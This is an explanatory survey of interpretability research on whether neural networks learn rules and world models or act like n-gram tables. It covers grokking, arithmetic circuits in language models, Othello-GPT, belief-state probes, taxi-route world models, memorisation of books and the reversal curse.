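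Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each number was a single token whose embedding started out random, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

An n-gram model would do worse than guessing on the held-out sums. Suppose "100 20 =" is one of them. The model has no count for that context, so it backs off to "20 =". About 34 training sums end this way, but none has the answer 7, because 100 is the only number that gives 7 when added to 20. A pattern that keeps the 100 and ignores the 20 fails for the same reason. The model's first choice would therefore always be wrong, while a random guess would be right one time in 113.

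At first the transformer failed as well. It soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had already reported such delays in *Grokking* and called them "grokking". In their most extreme example, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half. For some operations, the networks failed to generalise in the time allowed. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when given 95% of the table.

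A network can also learn the rule without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained on a larger share of the table, the losses on training and held-out sums fell together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same result for addition modulo 97.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the parameters how their network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

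1. The embedding converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. The attention heads and feed-forward layer combine the two numbers, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the final matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
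4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores, giving some frequencies more weight than others.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles. The first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) ≈ −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

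The next table shows the score of each possible answer, with equal weight on every frequency.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

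One frequency is enough to rank 2 first, but the answers next to it also score fairly high, a weakness that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Modulo 113, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, so the margin would be tiny. Using several frequencies solves this because each gives high scores to different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

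The method works equally well for sums that were not in the training data.

### Removing the waves

To check that the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss a lot. When they kept the five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. They also deleted the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's output that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, and the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a lower loss of 4.73.

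They then used the five frequencies to follow the rule's development during training. They measured the network's loss when it could use only these frequencies, and its loss on the training sums with these frequencies removed. The second loss should stay low for as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training sums or the held-out ones. But its loss with the five frequencies removed rose, and its loss with only those frequencies kept started to fall, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the rule. The sudden improvement on held-out sums came after that, as the network lost the remaining memorised answers.

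Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters. This favours the rule, because the rule works with smaller parameters than a table of answers does. Their own networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues didn't use it in their million-step example, so it can't be essential in every case.

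*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found traces of the rule even in networks that never generalised. These were simpler networks without attention, trained on data with many wrong answers, and they scored as low as 0.40%. The researchers took the angles from the parameters and put them into an idealised version of the network, which scored 95.8%. That score depended partly on the researchers already knowing what form the rule should take, but the angles came from the trained network.

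### Numbers on a helix

The modular networks learned only one operation, whereas a language model learns from sums scattered through ordinary text. Its training data probably includes most of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so it could answer these from memory. Correct answers alone therefore don't show whether it uses a rule.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models that got between 77% and 98% of these sums right. They found that each model represents numbers as a helix, which combines a line for the number's size with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers encodes the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

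To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave one model, GPT-J, a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its representation of that number with a helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's own representation of the right number raised it by 8.34, so the helix, which takes nine numbers to describe, had most of the effect of the full representation, which has 4,096. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09.

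Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models rotate the two numbers' helices to make a helix for the answer, much as the modular network adds angles. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the answer's helix, and later layers convert it into a token. But the researchers could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so the rotation is still a hypothesis.

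### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied four models, including two of the same three, and reached a different conclusion. They looked at what activates individual neurons. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and promotes answers in that range.

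A few such neurons can pick out an answer. Suppose one promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers that end in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 155 to 165. 158 is the only number that all three promote. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron follows its own crude pattern and no single procedure connects them.

They sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by the patterns they respond to, and 91% fitted at least one type. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems matching that type by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. They also looked at snapshots of a Pythia model during training and found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

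A bag of heuristics falls between a table of sums and the method children learn at school. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtractions, including ones that were not in the training data, so it generalises, unlike a table entry. But the combined boosts are sometimes too weak for the model to output the right answer, so the method makes mistakes that a correct algorithm would not.

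### Six months after August

The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers and answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It found 28 neurons in one feed-forward layer that do much of the addition in both cases. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

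The 28 neurons form groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of the neurons, for example, distinguish odd answers from even ones, and without them the model gives more probability to answers that are off by one. Each neuron on its own looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but the outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a point on a circle that encodes the answer, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account.

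When asked which month is six months after August, Llama first adds 6 and 8 to make 14 and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the intermediate result into an unrelated sum, which made the model answer 14. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied result was the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time, so the mistakes often came from the conversion. The same few neurons are used for both "six months after August" and "6 + 8 =", which are unrelated contexts in an n-gram table.

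Language models also represent the months on a circle, which Karkada and colleagues traced to counts of word pairs. At the layer where the addition takes place, Feucht and colleagues found no sign that Llama finds the answer by moving round that circle.

### A small table inside a larger procedure

Some models do contain lookup tables for arithmetic, but these are much smaller than a table of all sums. Anthropic's analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a "lookup-table feature", a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and leads to answers ending in 5. The researchers noticed it while the model was working out 36 + 59.

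The same feature was also active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

People add in a similar way. Children memorise a table of the 100 single-digit sums and apply it column by column to numbers of any length. Finding a lookup table inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network looks up whole answers.

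### Waves that come from counts

Like the circle of months, the waves might come from word counts. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that this is partly true. The frequencies of numbers in ordinary text already show cycles of 2, 5 and 10, probably because people often write round numbers. Every language model they examined had the same cycles in its embeddings.

But the cycles did not always reveal a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained probes to read that digit from the number's embedding, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probes scored 85 on a transformer but about zero on the bare frequencies and on an LSTM trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's cycle of 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

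They altered the training text to find out where the usable information came from. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another passage, keeping the numbers in sequence, the score dropped from 85 to 29. When they let the transformer see only two tokens at a time, it scored 41. Word vectors made directly from co-occurrence counts scored 27. So the transformer learns a good deal about numbers from short-range statistics, but much more from the wider context.

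### Adding long numbers

A model has almost certainly never seen a randomly chosen sum of two 20-digit numbers, so it can't answer from memory. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 sums with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which made few mistakes.

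Most of the mistakes were ones a person might make when adding in columns. The model either lined up the two numbers wrongly or misjudged a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. These two types accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. The models seem to be following a procedure unreliably rather than looking up answers in a table with missing entries.

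### When networks don't find the rule

Some networks keep memorising. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer that answered about 98% of familiar sums and subtractions correctly but scored 0% on held-out problems that combined 5 and 7, however long it was trained. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on about 500,000 sums in which each number was a single token. With one of their training methods, one run eventually generalised, while another that differed only in its random starting point never did.

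Networks can also learn a rule that is too narrow. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) reports that a very small transformer trained on every two-digit sum failed on three-digit sums. The training data covered every combination of two digits and a carry, so it contained every step needed for three-digit sums, but the network did not apply those steps to the longer numbers.

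Even the modular network's rule is narrow. Every number from 0 to 112 appeared in its training data, and only the pairings in the test were new. If one number had been missing, training would not have moved it to its place on the circle, and the network would have had no way to add it.

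## Do networks track a situation that the text only implies?

A sum such as 36 + 59 contains everything needed to work out the answer, but most text leaves something out. The record of a board game lists the moves without showing the board. A story in which Maria takes the last two eggs from the fridge implies that the fridge has no eggs left. The text that follows depends on this unstated situation, which researchers call a hidden state. Recent tokens are often enough for a good prediction. When they aren't, a predictor has to infer the hidden state from earlier text, as in the even process, where the state is a single bit.

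### A game without a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times without appearing in the record again.

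Each of the 60 squares that players can fill was a token whose embedding started out random. The network received no rules, no colours and no information about which squares are neighbours. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. An n-gram model with four moves of context would do much worse, because it would have no record of squares filled before those four moves.

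To test whether Othello-GPT had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed from its training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the remaining games chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen, so memorised games can't explain its accuracy. Counts of short runs of moves could not give so low an error rate either, because the last few moves don't determine which moves are legal. The test alone doesn't rule out such counts, because the short runs in the removed games also occur in others.

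### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong about 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20%.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT instead represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to switch between detecting "mine" and detecting "yours" every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty"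 classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. This representation suits the task because the rule about trapping the opponent's discs is the same for both players.

Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the board. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe could work out part of it on its own. Probes do better than guessing even on an untrained network. Using linear probes reduces this problem because they can compute so little, but doesn't eliminate it.

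### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses what the probe found, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read a different colour on one square, then let the network continue its calculation. The moves in the input stayed the same. If the network's predictions did not depend on its representation of the board, they should still fit the original game.

The network's predictions fitted the edited board. Without the edit, they differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of 2.68 moves, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10) just by adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

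Some of the edited boards could not arise in any legal game. The average error on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the best evidence against lookup, because no game in the training data could have led to such a board. The network must have computed the legal moves from the positions of the discs.

The internal board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may also use a simpler method there. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both methods at once.

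In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned similar representations of the board.

### Updating a belief

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but most text leaves the hidden state uncertain. A predictor can at best give each possible state a probability. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief, without implying that the predictor has a mind.

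Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its output might run 011010011. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to work out which part of the cycle comes next. After each symbol x, the new belief is:

P(new state) = Σ P(old state) × P(x and new state | old state) / P(x)

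The sum covers all the old states. At first, each of the three parts has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The fixed 1 always produces it, the random digit produces it half the time, and the fixed 0 never does, so their weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Dividing by their total, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The random digit follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows the random digit, so the next part is the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

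| Symbols so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random digit next | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After either "10" or "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after that must be 1 in the case of "10" and 0 in the case of "01". The two beliefs therefore differ even though they give the same prediction for the next symbol.

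Three symbols are always enough to identify the state here, so a 4-gram model could predict this process perfectly. Shai and colleagues studied two processes for which no fixed number of recent symbols is enough. In the first, a belief consists of three probabilities that can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear probe on a small transformer's activations reproduced this pattern, even on inputs not used to fit the probe. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

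The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about its state give the same next-token prediction. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The probe needed activations from all layers together.

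A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it wasn't obvious that it would represent beliefs this way. But Shai and colleagues used only probes and did not test whether the transformers relied on these beliefs to make predictions.

### Hidden states in a language model's prompt

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran that test on six existing language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters (F, Q or V) generated by a process with hidden states. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 processes themselves, so those 30 were almost certainly absent from the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state well, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers wrote an unrelated belief into the part of the activations that the probe had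 identified, the models' predictions became much worse. The predictions stayed about as good as before when the intervention kept the right belief.

The models' predictions were less impressive. For each family of processes, Qwen3.5-9B's median accuracy matched that of an approximation using only the last three to five letters. The smallest model sometimes did no better than one letter of context would allow. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations usually contained enough information for better predictions than the model made. But a belief often depends mainly on recent letters, so a network that summarised the last several letters might also do well on the probe.

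Strings of F and Q are also very unlike ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer, with a teacher model that wrote natural-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its writing. Probes could read beliefs about the variable from a student model trained on that text. They did nearly as well on a second student that had seen the same eight states without learning how one leads to another, with an R² only about 0.08 lower. Most of what the probes read therefore came from cues in the text, and a small part from the hidden process. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that in transformers trained on exchanges between two agents, probes could read a separate belief for each agent.

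### From Dallas to Austin

Ordinary text may imply a fact without stating it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that ended with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have associated "Dallas" with "Austin" because the two words often appear together, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

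The same analysis also found a small lookup table for adding digits. The researchers built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original's feed-forward neurons. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, so the researchers could trace how one concept led to another. For this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

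The researchers then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". A direct association with "Dallas" can't explain that answer, so the intermediate step, which appears nowhere in the prompt, affects what the model writes.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. After a line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote different words earlier in the line to suit "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.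 By the end of the second line, a 5-gram model would no longer have "grab it" in its context, and it would not choose earlier words to prepare for a rhyme.

The model often used the same features in different languages. When the researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. A change taken from English would not affect separate tables of French and Chinese word sequences. English still had some advantages, such as stronger direct links from the shared features to English words.

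These examples are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the computation. They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. In the "small" example, one important step worked by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the method can't trace. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong, such as activating the synonym features at six times their normal level. The experiments are good evidence that these intermediate steps exist, but they don't show how often the model relies on them.

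### Taxi rides through an impossible city

A network can make nearly perfect predictions with a poor representation of the hidden state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

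Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "north-east". Some transformers learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly altered shortest routes, and some from random ones. All predicted a legal next turn almost every time. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

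Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both routes, since the taxi is in the same place. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
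|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate distorted the map much less, so occasional random errors don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

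They found the same weakness in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the answer. Two sets of clues that leave the same seatings possible should also allow the same further clues, but GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it followed this rule. Othello-GPT did well on these tests when trained on random games and poorly when trained on championship games. Varied training data seems to matter a great deal, perhaps because expert games and shortest routes leave out many legal situations.

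### The map inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random routes and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The network also used this information. They changed the represented location to an intersection next to the destination, and for 94% of intersections, the network chose the turn that led from the new location to the destination in more than half of the test cases.

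The network made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's location on the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long, difficult trips, the signal for the current location weakens, and the network can confuse that location with another. Trips in Vafa and colleagues' map test typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with nine in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, success on the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This was only a partial fix, but a clearer location signal would not have helped at all if the network's map were incoherent.

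This answers the criticism for only one kind of training. In the model trained on shortest routes, the researchers could read the location with the same accuracy at only 13% of intersections, and most of the streets were missing too. The model was still good at finding short routes, even though it hadn't learned most of the city.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's law of gravity, which was used to generate the data, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

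To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, they trained it further on a few examples of the force and examined how it generalized to other cases. Unlike probing, this tests what a network learns easily from further training. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was right. One formula used a single mass and ignored distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

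In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each starting with its own random embedding, so nothing in the input showed that neighbouring bins were close together. The trained embeddings recovered the order of the bins only roughly, which makes distances hard to calculate.

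Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise during training. With 100 past positions, it represented the size and shape of each orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), which suggests that it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. With only two past positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999). A trigram model has the same amount of context, but two positions are enough to apply a law of motion because they give the planet's position and approximate velocity.

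The evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than it looks from the numbers. In Liu and colleagues' data, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input. They probed the network but did not intervene on it, and they did not repeat the further-training test that the original network had failed. Still, the ellipses plausibly explain how a network can predict orbits well without Newton's law or a table of past orbits.

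### Enough of the board to move

These failures are evidence against the strongest claims about what networks learn from prediction, but they don't show that the networks are n-gram models. With 7,000 bins for each coordinate, a planet can have 49 million possible positions, and there are about 2.4 × 10^15 possible pairs of positions. The training set had only 20 billion tokens, so counts of exact sequences could not produce such accurate predictions for new solar systems. The taxi models also have an advantage over counting, because after a few turns the starting point would be outside a short n-gram window, and "north, north, east" doesn't reveal where a taxi is or which turns are legal there.

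The results better fit a third view, that networks learn the parts of a situation that help with the predictions they were trained to make and may leave out the rest. Vafa and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in Othello. They took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but even then they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. In further tests, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. An n-gram model instead groups positions by their most recent moves, which is much less useful.

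The two kinds of structure can also coexist. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, even though it could tell the intersections apart. In a smaller model that they followed through training, this grouping appeared before the network learned to distinguish individual intersections. Partial structure may therefore be a stage in learning a fuller map, at least when a fuller map helps the network predict its training data. It helps much less when the network is trained on shortest routes, because a taxi that always takes the best route never visits most of the situations in which a fuller map would be useful.

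## Where do language models still behave like n-gram models?

Language models can learn rules and track situations, but some of their behaviour resembles that of an n-gram model. They copy long passages, do better when the right answer is a common phrase, fail to reverse facts they have learned, and fail at familiar puzzles when the pieces have new names. Such behaviour supports the comparison only if a count-based model would behave the same way and other kinds of learner would not. It is also weaker evidence if it fades in larger models or in reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

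### Copying whole books

An n-gram model with long contexts copies its training text, as the 4-gram model of Shakespeare did with *King John*. Infini-gram, which matches contexts of any length, could reproduce any book in its collection if prompted with a passage that appears only in that book.

A neural network can also reproduce long passages of its training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to the next 50 tokens of a book given the previous 50. On ordinary text, a model with a perplexity of 4 gives a typical run of 50 tokens a probability of about 4^−50, or 10^−30. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the probabilities were extremely high throughout. Given only the book's first line, about 60 tokens, the model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. *Probabilistic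 "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the same code produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence.

Networks are too small to store most of their training text this way, and what they do memorise depends heavily on repetition. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models seldom memorise text that appears only a few times in the training data, and removing duplicates cut the memorised text in their output about tenfold. Infini-gram, by contrast, can copy a page exactly even if it occurs only once.

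Larger networks need less repetition to memorise text, so in this respect they become more like n-gram tables as they grow. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models further on 200 documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the documents, while Llama 2 70B had memorised 47% and Llama 3.1 70B 67%. At 70 billion parameters, a single pass was enough to memorise about 5%. Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce over 10% of a control set before the experiment began. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also found that memorisation rises steadily with size, though a more capable model does not always memorise more.

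But most of what a model writes is not copied. In the infini-gram experiments, randomly sampled text from Llama 2 70B overlapped with web text about as much as human writing does. Studies that count the new n-grams in generated text don't fully agree. In 2021, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that models including GPT-2 produced fewer new short sequences than people do, but more new long ones. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia models produced more new short sequences than people do and fewer new long ones. They also found less novelty in larger models.

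Copying shows that a network can store text, but the network may also have other ways to write it. People memorise text too, and an actor who can recite *King John* can still write an original letter.

### The pull of a likely answer

A simple cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a common way to hide spoilers online, and a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with each shift. GPT-4 decoded the shift-13 version correctly but turned the shift-12 version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

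The probability of the answer mattered as much as the rarity of the task. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that occurs much more often in text.

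Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English text. Suppose a model decodes the letters imperfectly, so that the correct answer fits the message only 100 times better than a familiar phrase. If the familiar phrase is 1,000 times more likely as English, it will be 10 times more probable overall. If the model decodes more accurately and the correct answer fits 100,000 times better, the correct answer will be 100 times more probable.

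An n-gram model can supply only the second factor. It cannot decode a coded message it has never seen, because it has no useful counts for it. Old speech recognisers are a closer comparison. They combined evidence from the sound with n-gram probabilities, so they too could output a common phrase instead of the one the speaker said. People make a similar mistake when they overlook a misprint in a familiar phrase. Any learner that uses expectations to make up for uncertain evidence will tend to make such errors, whether or not its expectations come from counts.

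If unreliable calculation is part of the cause, reasoning step by step should help. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did about as well on rare versions of the original tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

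But o1 still showed the effect. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens before giving an unlikely answer. On the acronym task, it used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, although its accuracy was almost the same. These results are for a preview version from September 2024 and don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

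### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success.

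GPT-4 may have seen more text about the celebrities than about their parents. The researchers therefore trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked questions like "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" In a second set of facts, the name came before the description in training. When given one of these descriptions, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

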